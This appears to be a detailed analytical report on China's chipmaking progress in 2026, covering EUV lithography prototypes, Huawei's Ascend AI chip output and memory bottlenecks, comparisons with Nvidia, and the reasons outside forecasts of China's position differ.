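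The two people told Reuters that the former ASML engineers were essential. Many were recently retired engineers born in China, who faced fewer professional restrictions after leaving the company. One person said a new recruit received a large signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, and another confirmed that recruits used false identities. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and graduates who reassemble a part successfully get a bonus.

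The prototype's main weakness is its optics, because the researchers have struggled to get mirrors like those from Zeiss. A team can learn a good deal by taking apart a laser or a wafer stage, but it learns less about how to polish and coat a mirror by studying a finished one. Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a light source with enough power, good reliability and little contamination would be "meaningful progress". He considers the project technically feasible and thinks it benefits from ASML having already shown which approach works.

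The 2028 target is for working chips from the prototype, a much earlier stage than making chips in volume at a reasonable cost. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that chipmakers did not produce commercial chips with its machines until 2019. ASML had shipped its first EUV machines by 2006, according to Low and colleagues, so customers needed about 13 more years to reach commercial production. Chinese engineers could be faster because they can copy proven choices. But even if they meet the 2028 target, a factory would still need a machine that runs reliably day and night.

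According to ifeng's account of the Fouquet interview, ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025, expected to deliver about 65 in 2026 and aimed for more than 80 in 2027.

### Does China already have an ASML machine?

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China. As Gore-Langton reports, ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any component specially designed for one. It also argued that its machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing, so nobody could move and run one without its knowledge. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. Other officials said anonymously that they had indications ASML was not acting in good faith, but declined to produce evidence.

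ASML's denial is persuasive for a complete machine, because the company would probably notice if one disappeared from a customer's factory. It is less persuasive for individual parts, which a dealer could have resold without telling ASML. The denial could therefore be true even if the Shenzhen prototype contains ASML parts, as Reuters's sources said it does. The sources did not say whether the salvaged parts came from EUV or DUV machines.

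An ASML machine in China would still be hard to copy. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, argue that engineers with access to one could learn faster about individual components and some of the design choices. They would not learn how ASML got thousands of processes to work together, or gain its experience of failed attempts, its relations with suppliers or its ability to keep the machine running. Small errors in temperature, vibration or cleanliness can reduce yield, and taking the machine apart does not show how ASML learned to control them.

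Gilli and colleagues' argument is strongest for a country that starts with only the hardware. The Shenzhen team reportedly includes engineers who worked on these problems at ASML, so it would have some of the experience that can't be gained by stealing a machine. But it would not have ASML's suppliers, which may be why the optics are still a problem.

### Langdao's 15-watt light source

Langdao Silex, the startup whose staff estimate that its EUV light source is 90% domestic, came out of Tsinghua University's gas-discharge plasma laboratory in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The source it displayed in October 2026, however, is laser-driven. Staff estimate that mass production is three to five years away, which would be between late 2029 and late 2031. That is after the government's target for chips from the Shenzhen prototype, which already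 has a light source.

Langdao's product page lists a source with a 1,000-watt laser, an output of more than 15 watts of EUV light and more than 100 hours of continuous operation. EconoTimes could not verify that the model on the page was the one on display. The page does not specify where Langdao measured the 15 watts. If the company measured the light at the plasma, less would reach the rest of the machine, because the mirror that collects it loses some.

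ASML's figures show how far 15 watts is from what a factory needs. The time it takes to expose a wafer depends on the dose, which is the energy that must land on each square centimetre of resist:

exposure time = (dose × wafer area) ÷ (source power × share of light that reaches the wafer)

In 2018 ASML's machines could expose 125 wafers an hour with a 250-watt source, at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 700 square centimetres, so it needs 14 joules. The machine spends 29 seconds on each wafer. If half of that is exposure and the rest is moving and aligning wafers, the source gives off 3,600 joules during the 14.4 seconds of exposure, and about 0.4% of its light reaches the resist.

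With the same mirrors, a 15-watt source would deliver about 0.06 watts to the wafer. Supplying the 14 joules would take four minutes, so the machine would finish about 14 wafers an hour. Advanced layers often need a larger dose. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, exposure would take six minutes and the machine would finish fewer than ten wafers an hour. ASML's current standard machine, the NXE:3800E, exposes about 220 wafers an hour at that dose.

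If a chip needs EUV for 15 of its layers, the 15-watt machine could complete those layers on about 460 wafers in 30 days of nonstop running, while the ASML machine could do so on more than 10,000. A factory would need about 23 of the weaker machines to replace one of ASML's, each with its own mirrors and stages.

| Source | EUV power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Langdao | More than 15 W | Prototype, October 2026 |
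| ASML, 2018 | 250 W | Volume production |
| ASML, 2022 | 500 W | Prototype |
| ASML, April 2025 | 1,000 W | Demonstration |

Langdao could raise the output with a stronger laser. It now uses 1,000 watts of laser power to produce 15 watts of EUV light, so at the same ratio a 250-watt source would need a laser of about 17,000 watts. A stronger laser also creates more heat and tin debris, making it harder to keep the mirror clean and the output steady. One hundred hours of operation is only about four days, while a chip factory runs its machines for months. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, also identifies output power and long-term stability as the main engineering challenges.

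The prototype could still be useful. A low-power source is enough to inspect masks or test resists, and Chinese companies would need to do both before they could use EUV in production. Langdao calls the model listed on its product page a low-power source.

### Where each project stood by December 2026

| Project | Stage | Evidence | Stated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE's 28 nm immersion machine | Announced repeatedly, with no confirmed use in a factory | Chinese media reports and a statement by an investor | Delivery in 2021, later in 2023 |
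| Yuliangsheng's immersion machine | Trial at SMIC in 2025 | *Financial Times* report, recalled by Sputnik | Commercial volume production in about 2027 |
| Aishengna's immersion machine | Small-scale production, and possibly customer trials | One source for Potkin, two for The Information on planned deliveries, and a Digitimes report of five machines delivered | About five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 |
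| Shenzhen EUV machine | Prototype that produces light but, as of December 2025, no working chips | Two people who spoke to Reuters, with some support from patents, job advertisements and auctions | Working chips by 2028, or by 2030 according to insiders |
| Langdao's EUV light source | Prototype of one part of a machine | Public display and the company's own specifications, reported by EconoTimes | Mass production of the source in three to five years |

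## How many AI chips can China make, and how good are they?

SMIC still uses imported immersion lithography machines to print its most advanced chips, and it can probably make more AI logic dies with them than Huawei can use. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei would produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, with less than 4% of the total peak computing power of Nvidia's output. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes production figures, so analysts estimate production from the number of wafers, the share of dies that work and the supply of memory.

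### From a wafer to a finished chip

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. Huawei's Ascend AI dies used a fairly small part of that capacity, because phone processors made better business sense. Huawei was also buying tools for the factories linked to it, and SemiAnalysis estimated that it spent $7.3 billion on these tools in 2024.

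Yield again depends on a die's area A and the rate of fatal defects D, as Y = exp(−D × A). SMIC does not publish D, so Epoch AI starts by assuming that 70% of Kirin 9020 dies work. That phone processor measures 137 square millimetres, which makes D equal to −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 per square centimetre. At that defect rate, larger dies do much worse:

| Die | Area | Dies that fit on a wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
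|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | about 460 | 70% | about 320 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | about 143 | 35% | about 50 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | about 80 | 18% | about 14 |
| Close to the largest printable | 800 mm² | about 65 | 12% | about 8 |

Both Ascend chips need two logic dies, so one wafer would supply enough for about 25 of the 950 chips or seven of the 910Cs. A 910C is faster on paper, at about 0.8 H100-equivalents against 0.5 for the 950, but a wafer of 950 dies would provide more than twice as much computing power. This is probably why Huawei made the newer 950's dies smaller. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought the drop in performance could mean that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful AI chips in quantity. The two explanations are compatible, because smaller dies help most when the defect rate is high.

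Splitting the logic between two dies helps for the same reason. An 800 mm² die would work 12% of the time. With two 400 mm² dies, the factory can test each one and pair the good ones, so about 35% of the silicon ends up in a usable pair.

The results depend heavily on Epoch AI's assumption that 70% of the dies for the Kirin phone chip work. At 60%, the estimated yield of the 910C's dies would fall from 18% to 8%, and at 80% it would rise to 34%.

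Packaging then loses another fifth of the chips, on Epoch AI's assumption. The whole chain comes down to one line:

finished chips = the smaller of (working logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) × packaging yield

Epoch AI's mix for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. At the yields above, Huawei would need about 4,500 wafers a month to make them, less than a tenth of the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have. At half those yields, it would need about 9,000. Smaller designers have less claim on SMIC's wafers and could still run short.

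### Memory sets the total

By September 2025 SemiAnalysis considered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the bottleneck. It thought SMIC could make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million older 910Bs, but expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 Ascend chips of all kinds because it lacked HBM. According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese negotiators had also asked Washington to relax controls on HBM, but had not asked for access to TSMC or lithography tools.

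Evidence from 2026 supports this. *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says that Huawei had recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, telling customers that components were in short supply. Huawei did not name the components, but the 950DT is the version that needs HBM.

To make HBM, CXMT has to convert production lines for ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Even the 2028 figure would be only about a fifth of CXMT's memory wafers.

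Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate Ascend chip production. It treats each figure as the rate CXMT reaches in December, and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it. Chips finished in 2026 therefore contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between about August 2025 and July 2026, when its rate was still far below 30,000 a month. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as rivals such as Cambricon and Alibaba buy more. It assumes that Huawei gets all the HBM from XMC, which produces a tenth as much as CXMT.

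The estimate for 2026 is about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. Without the two assumptions about timing, counting 30,000 wafers a month for all twelve months would give nearly a million. The estimate also assumes that Huawei ships the 96-gigabyte version of the chip, whose memory stacks probably have eight layers. CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce those than the twelve-layer stacks in the 144-gigabyte version.

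Other forecasts vary widely with the estimated supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis expected Chinese companies to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. The researcher Erich Grunewald estimated 7 million stacks, enough for 590,000. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so 7 million could fill 875,000 packages. Grunewald's figure of 590,000 therefore implies that about a third of the memory goes to other companies or into packages that fail. SemiAnalysis's 250,000 is 2 million divided by eight, which allows for no such loss. Losing a third would lower it to about 170,000.

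A fixed number of memory stacks would supply twice as many 950DTs as 910Cs, because a 950DT has four stacks and a 910C has eight. But the 950DT's stacks must be larger and faster, and a memory maker may produce fewer of them from the same wafers. Estimates in stacks are therefore hard to compare unless the analyst also gives the stacks' capacity in gigabytes.

### Epoch AI's count for 2026

Huawei gets round the shortage by using different memory in different chips. Epoch AI models each memory source separately. The table below converts Epoch AI's chip counts into H100-equivalents. A 910C counts as about 0.81, because Tom's Hardware gives its speed on 16-bit numbers as 800 trillion operations a second, against 989 trillion for the H100.

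| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM type, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.81 | 348,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | 888,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000, and rounding probably explains the difference. Chips with foreign memory supply about 44% of the computing power, while those with Chinese HBM supply 14%.

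The 910C figure depends on how much stockpiled foreign memory Huawei has left. Epoch AI starts with 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes and attributes 80% of them to Huawei, about 166 million gigabytes. It estimates that by the end of 2025 Huawei had made 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. At a packaging yield of 80%, those chips used about 122 million gigabytes. At the same yield, the remaining 45 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and smuggled memory accounts for the other 150,000.

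The number of chips the stockpile can still support is one large estimate minus another, so a small change in either can change it a lot. If the packaging yield had been 70% instead of 80%, the stockpile would support about 150,000 further chips instead of 280,000. The result is the same if Huawei's share of the stockpile is 70% instead of 80%.

The 950PR figure, which makes up half of all the chips in the estimate, is weak for a different reason, because Epoch AI took it from a press report of how many Huawei planned to ship. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because both figures draw on Huawei's plans.

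The comparison with Nvidia is more robust. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. If Huawei made only half the planned 950PRs, its share would drop from just under 4% to about 3%. At the end of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei, its share would be 6%.

Huawei's output is much larger relative to China's existing supply. ChinaTalk estimated China's total supply of AI computing power at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, based on how much computing China's models need, was nearly the same, though ChinaTalk is confident of it only to within a factor of ten. If the figure is about right, Huawei's 2026 chips would equal almost a third of that supply.

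### Targets and other estimates

Huawei aimed to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across all its models, according to a September 2025 Bloomberg report summarised in RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. The targets included dies already in stock and took account of Huawei's own yield estimates, according to the report's text on a blog of IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society. The Council on Foreign Relations deliberately used high assumptions to test whether Huawei could catch up even under those assumptions.

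| Published | Source | Ascend chips | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS | At most 200,000 in 2025 | Official's estimate of capacity |
| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025 | Estimate from supply data |
| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | About 300,000 in 2026 | Forecast without foreign HBM |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg, in RCR Wireless | 600,000 910Cs in 2026 | Huawei's reported target |
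| Late 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | 800,000 in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027 | Deliberately high assumption |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 800,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026 | Median estimate |

Some of the estimates differ because the sources count different things. Huawei's target of 1.6 million is for dies, enough for at most 800,000 chips with two dies each. SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 is a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate, but their figures for chips with Chinese HBM are close, at 250,000 to 300,000 and 240,000 respectively. The rest of Epoch AI's total consists of chips with foreign memory and the 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. SemiAnalysis had considered memory slower than HBM unsuitable for leading language models.

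Morgan Stanley estimated that demand for computing power in China could reach 646 billion yuan by 2030, The Straits Times reported in September 2026. The estimate does not cover how much Chinese chipmakers can supply.

### Ascend and Nvidia, chip by chip

The closest Nvidia equivalent to the Ascend 950DT is the B300, one of the main chips Nvidia is selling in 2026. The 950DT has no authoritative price, so Epoch AI assumes $20,000, half the price it uses for the B300.

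| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed on 4-bit numbers, trillion operations a second | 2,000 | 13,500 | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 4 | 8 | 2 times |
| Peak speed per dollar, trillion operations a second | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar, gigabytes a second | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |

The comparison favours Huawei most when memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed, as when a language model writes a long answer. Huawei's price rise may have removed that advantage. If the price of the 950DT rose from $20,000 to $32,000, the B300 would offer 5.4 times as much peak speed and 1.6 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar.

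The cheaper 950PR is in a lower class. It matches Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which is not one of Nvidia's top AI chips, in peak speed on 4-bit numbers and in memory bandwidth (1.6 terabytes a second). Epoch AI suggests that American AI companies may use the Nvidia card for the same job as the 950PR, processing users' prompts.

Measured performance can fall well short of these specifications. According to a press report quoted in Lockwood's notes on the Ascend 910 series, research by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek suggested that a 910C ran models at about 60% of the speed of an H100. Its H100-equivalent figure is 81%, so the chip delivered about three-quarters of the speed that figure predicts. This is one company's result with one set of software, and it is weak evidence about training performance.

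### Very large linked systems

In July 2026 Huawei exhibited a machine with 1,024 Ascend 950 chips and a peak speed of 2 exaflops on 4-bit numbers, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A rack of 72 Nvidia B300 chips reaches about 1 exaflop, so Huawei's machine uses about 14 times as many chips to reach about twice the peak speed. The extra chips also need power, cooling and connections.

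Huawei planned to ship the full design, which joins 8,192 chips, in the last quarter of 2026. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed at the same time. Huawei achieved this with the 384 chips of its CloudMatrix, but Epoch AI explains that it cannot do so with thousands. The full design links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups through another layer of switches. Each chip can send data into this network at 1 terabyte a second, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

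How much this matters depends on the model. Many recent language models are divided into "experts", each of which handles only some of the words. A large system can spread the experts over more chips, so each chip has less to store and calculate. The chips then exchange many tiny messages, 96% of them two bytes long according to Huawei. For such traffic, how quickly a chip can send and receive messages matters more than how much data one link can carry. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's engineering could narrow the gap in practice, but found too little evidence from real use to conclude that the gap is closed.

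TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems by September. At 384 chips each, that would be at least 384,000 chips, well within the 610,000 910Cs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei made in 2025. Wallstreetcn attributed the 1,000 systems to the newer 950 instead, which is implausible because even at 1,024 chips each they would contain about a million Ascend 950s, nearly as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

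### Software and the training problem

Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Training is a harder test for chips than running a finished model because thousands of them must work in step for weeks, and a fault in any chip or in the software connecting them can stop the run.

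An Epoch AI analysis of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western chips. As of September 2026, leading laboratories such as DeepSeek still trained mostly on Nvidia's chips but increasingly ran finished models on Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times.

Running models is nonetheless a large market. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so either the deliveries will continue well into 2027 or other customers will get very few. The order is equivalent to about 80,000 H100s.

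Huawei has also worked on its software, CANN. Earlier Ascend chips needed programs in a style that suited the hardware but was hard to write and incompatible with code for Nvidia's chips. The 950 adds circuits for the style that Nvidia's CUDA uses, although they take up space on a smaller die. In September 2025 Huawei promised to publish the source code of CANN and other core software by the end of the year. A year later it reported that outsiders made up 61% of CANN's developers, with more than 5,200 people active each month. According to Huawei's account of its September 2026 conference, developers can also install support for Ascend directly from the website of PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building AI models.

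That account adds that developers have trained more than 40 models on Ascend from the start. It does not give the models' sizes, so it is unclear whether any needed a training run as demanding as R2's. Epoch AI thinks CANN could plausibly catch up as a shortage of Nvidia chips pushes Chinese laboratories onto Ascend, where their engineers find faults that Huawei then fixes. But it found that in 2026 Chinese laboratories still used Nvidia's chips when they could get them.

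### What Huawei announced in September 2026

In 2025 Huawei planned to release the 950PR in early 2026, the 950DT late that year, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, Caixin Global (2025) reported. On 17 September 2026 it split the 960 into two chips and brought both forward. According to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026), the 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter. The 970 and 980 are to follow in 2028 and 2029.

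The 960DT can perform 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 4,000 trillion on 4-bit ones, twice the 950's speed, according to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026). It would be the first Ascend chip to match the H100's peak speed, more than four years after the H100 went on sale.

Before the 960DT's new date was announced, Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead in peak speed per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, comparing Nvidia's new Rubin chip with Huawei's 950. If the 960DT arrives on time, Nvidia's lead over Huawei's best chip would be just under nine times for most of that year.

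Complete systems have not moved forward by nearly as much. Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* reported that Huawei's 2025 plan was for a system of up to 15,488 Ascend 960s at the end of 2027. The system Huawei presented in 2026 has 4,096 chips. Wallstreetcn reports that an air-cooled version will go on sale in the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one in the fourth. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a consultant who was impressed that Huawei had "achieved this upgrade in just a year", but customers could not yet buy the system at the time.

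The smaller system has up to 1 petabyte of HBM, or about 250 gigabytes per chip. The 2025 plan worked out at about 288 gigabytes per chip. Huawei may have rounded the newer figure down, or it may have reduced the memory in each chip because HBM is scarce.

A 960DT needs much more HBM than the 96-gigabyte 950DT. It would use about 250 gigabytes for each H100-equivalent of computing power, compared with about 190 for the 950DT. As long as memory supply limits China's total computing power, launching the 960DT earlier would therefore give customers faster chips without increasing that total. To increase it, Huawei would need more HBM, from CXMT or from abroad. The Information has reported that Huawei is counting largely on Korean memory for the 960DT.

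Huawei also announced optical connectors that sit close to the chips and convert their signals to light. It says 5,500 of them replace 48,000 ordinary optical modules in the new system, saving more than 550 kilowatts and doubling the time between failures. In one Huawei simulation of training with 100,000 chips, its large systems used 2.75 times as large a share of the chips' peak speed as ordinary eight-chip servers did. For training at the same scale, a Huawei executive at the event described a rise from 20% to 35%, or 1.75 times. The two estimates may rest on different comparisons, and no customer has published a measurement.

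TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that customers in China could rent Ascend 950 systems through Huawei's cloud from 30 September, and customers abroad from 30 November. Foreign developers may then be able to test the chip without buying one.

### Output to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI's projections after 2026 count only Ascend chips with Chinese-made HBM. On that basis, Huawei's output rises from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to about 1 million in 2028, while Nvidia's rises from 23 million to nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much. The reasons for the gap change over the two years:

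| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Computing power produced | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth produced | 71 times | 32 times |

CXMT's expansion accounts for the first row. The second gets worse for Huawei because Nvidia's chips improve faster than its own.

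The projections leave out chips made with smuggled memory and chips that don't use HBM, probably including the 950PR. Together these supply most of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Epoch AI thought Huawei had no plans to use slower memory in later chips, but Huawei has since announced a separate 960PR. If that chip doesn't use HBM either, Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028 could be well above the projection. Smuggling would have to reach an implausible scale to matter as much. Huawei would produce about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia if it obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as it could get from Chinese makers in 2028, which would cost more than $40 billion.

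Epoch AI offers only a rough scenario for 2030. In it, Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which gives Huawei enough to make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Some analysts expect China to have 1.4 million memory wafers a month by 2030, which would reduce the range to roughly 8 to 13 million.

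If memory were plentiful, SMIC's logic wafers might become the limit. The scenario assumes that every chip is an Ascend 980 with eight times the 950's speed. If Huawei got that speed by adding silicon, and SMIC's transistors became only 20% denser, each chip would need about 13 dies the size of the 950's. At the 35% yield calculated earlier, making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would take roughly 80,000 to 125,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis forecasts that SMIC's entire advanced capacity in 2027 will be 80,000 a month. Better yields or a more efficient design would lower the requirement.

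### Stacking logic dies

Most of the planned improvement up to 2029 has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Huawei's 950 and 960 chips use the same SMIC process, N+3, and Epoch AI expects the process after N+3 to raise transistor density by only about 20%. Huawei's longer-term plan, LogicFolding, is to stack one layer of logic on another, which fits twice as many transistors of the same size above each square millimetre. Signals can also travel a short distance between layers instead of a long one across the die, which can make the chip faster.

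Huawei is starting with phone chips. It reports that its first folded Kirin, for 2026, has 54% higher density, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed. Huawei measured the power saving with the chip running at a lower speed and voltage, and the higher speed at full voltage, so the chip does not achieve both gains at once. Huawei also folded only the most important parts of the chip.

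An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip. If a factory bonds whole wafers, it can't discard the bad dies first, so a stacked chip works only if both layers do. With a 70% yield per layer, about half of the stacked Kirin chips would work. With 400 mm² dies and a 35% yield per layer, about 12% would work, and with 800 mm² dies, fewer than 2% would. These figures exclude bonding failures. Heat adds to the difficulty, since a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend chip draws hundreds.

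Huawei sells tens of millions of the phones, so making them should give its suppliers practice. The export controls do not cover most of the tools for a two-layer stack, but they cover more of what Huawei would need to improve yields and add a third layer. Huawei may need that third layer to meet its 2031 goal of matching the density of a 1.4 nm process.

Huawei does not plan to fold an Ascend chip until the 990 in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, using TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that two stacked layers made with that process would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of chip surface, compared with 137 million for a 2028 Ascend chip.

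## Why do outside assessments disagree, and which have held up?

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Other outsiders looking at the same companies conclude that Huawei is falling further behind, that China is close behind the United States, or that export controls have helped to create a competitor. Some of these people disagree about facts, while others only seem to disagree because they are comparing single chips rather than whole industries, or have different years in mind.

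### The main judgements

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire makes the most detailed case that Huawei is losing ground. The Trump administration had just announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, a decision McGuire opposed. He calculated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

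Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said repeatedly in 2025 that China was close behind in AI. By December 2026 his argument was narrower. He told two House committees that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market where it could build scale, technology and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). His written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), did not mention Huawei. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *New York Times* in November 2026 that China would overtake the United States in chips (Stan, *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump*, 2026).

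Kessler, the head of BIS, testified on 12 June 2025 that Huawei would make "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Two days earlier, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said that China was only three to six months behind in AI. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reports both statements. They don't conflict, because Kessler was counting one company's chips and Sacks was talking about AI as a whole.

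ASML's Fouquet said in April 2025 that China was "many, many years" from making an EUV lithography machine, according to TrendForce's *ASML* (2025). The experts in Jo's October 2026 report doubted that China would have a viable one within a decade.

| Who and when | Judgement | How firmly stated | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, December 2025 | Huawei is falling further behind | Closing the gap is "virtually impossible" | Argues for keeping the controls |
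| Epoch AI, 2026 | Three to four years behind until at least 2030 | Median estimates with ranges | Research group that sells no chips |
| Huang, 2025 and 2026 | China is close behind, and controls help Huawei | Flat statements | Nvidia wants to sell in China |
| Ren, November 2026 | China will overtake the United States in chips | Flat statement | Founded and runs Huawei |
| Kessler, June 2025 | At most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 | An upper limit | Administers the controls |
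| Fouquet, April 2025 | Chinese EUV is "many, many years" away | No date or probability | ASML sells to China and has no rival in EUV |
| Korean professors and other experts, October 2026 | No viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade | Doubt, with a time limit | South Korean chipmakers compete with China's |

### What each person measured

McGuire gives Huawei's lag as a multiple and Epoch AI gives it in years, which is why one sees a widening gap and the other a steady one. If Nvidia's chips improve at a constant rate and Huawei stays a fixed time behind, the two measures are linked:

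multiple = 2^(years behind ÷ years Nvidia takes to double its speed)

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's chips had doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, a chip four years behind is about seven times slower, which is close to the 6.75-fold gap between Huawei's Ascend 950 and Nvidia's B300. The match is only rough because the two figures use different number formats. A four-year lag would become a 17-fold gap only if Nvidia's chips doubled in speed about once a year. Huawei's lag in years can therefore hold steady while the gap in speed between its best chip and Nvidia's widens.

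Whether China appears to be gaining on Nvidia depends on which chips an analyst counts. Under McGuire's deliberately high assumptions, Huawei's computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI, which counts chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), projects a rise from about 0.5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 to about 1% in 2028, and from 1.4% to 3.2% of its memory bandwidth. The trends differ because McGuire starts from Huawei's whole output, much of which has used foreign parts, while Epoch AI starts from a Chinese HBM supply that barely existed in 2025.

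Figures for the home market are harder to reconcile. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, says that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI-chip market in 2025 (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). TrendForce gave all foreign suppliers only 34% of the AI-server market that year. Nvidia can't have a larger share than all foreign companies combined, so the two must be measuring different things. For example, Nvidia's share would be higher by spending than by number of chips, because its chips are more expensive.

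China's total computing power is a separate measure from its chip production, because Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. ChinaTalk estimated the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which only about 904,000 came from Chinese chip companies. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C made up about 700,000 of those, and many contained TSMC dies and Korean memory. The 2.8 million figure is therefore useful for judging whether Chinese developers have enough computing power, but judging whether China could manage without foreign suppliers would require a figure below 904,000.

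### Foreign forecasts of Chinese EUV

Forecasters often don't say which milestone in Chinese EUV they are predicting, so the following forecasts could all come true despite their different dates. Reuters' sources were referring to working chips from the Shenzhen prototype, which the government wants by 2028 and insiders expect closer to 2030. Epoch AI expects China's efforts to build advanced lithography machines to produce results only after 2030. The experts Jo interviewed gave a timeline of a decade, to about 2036, for a commercially viable machine.

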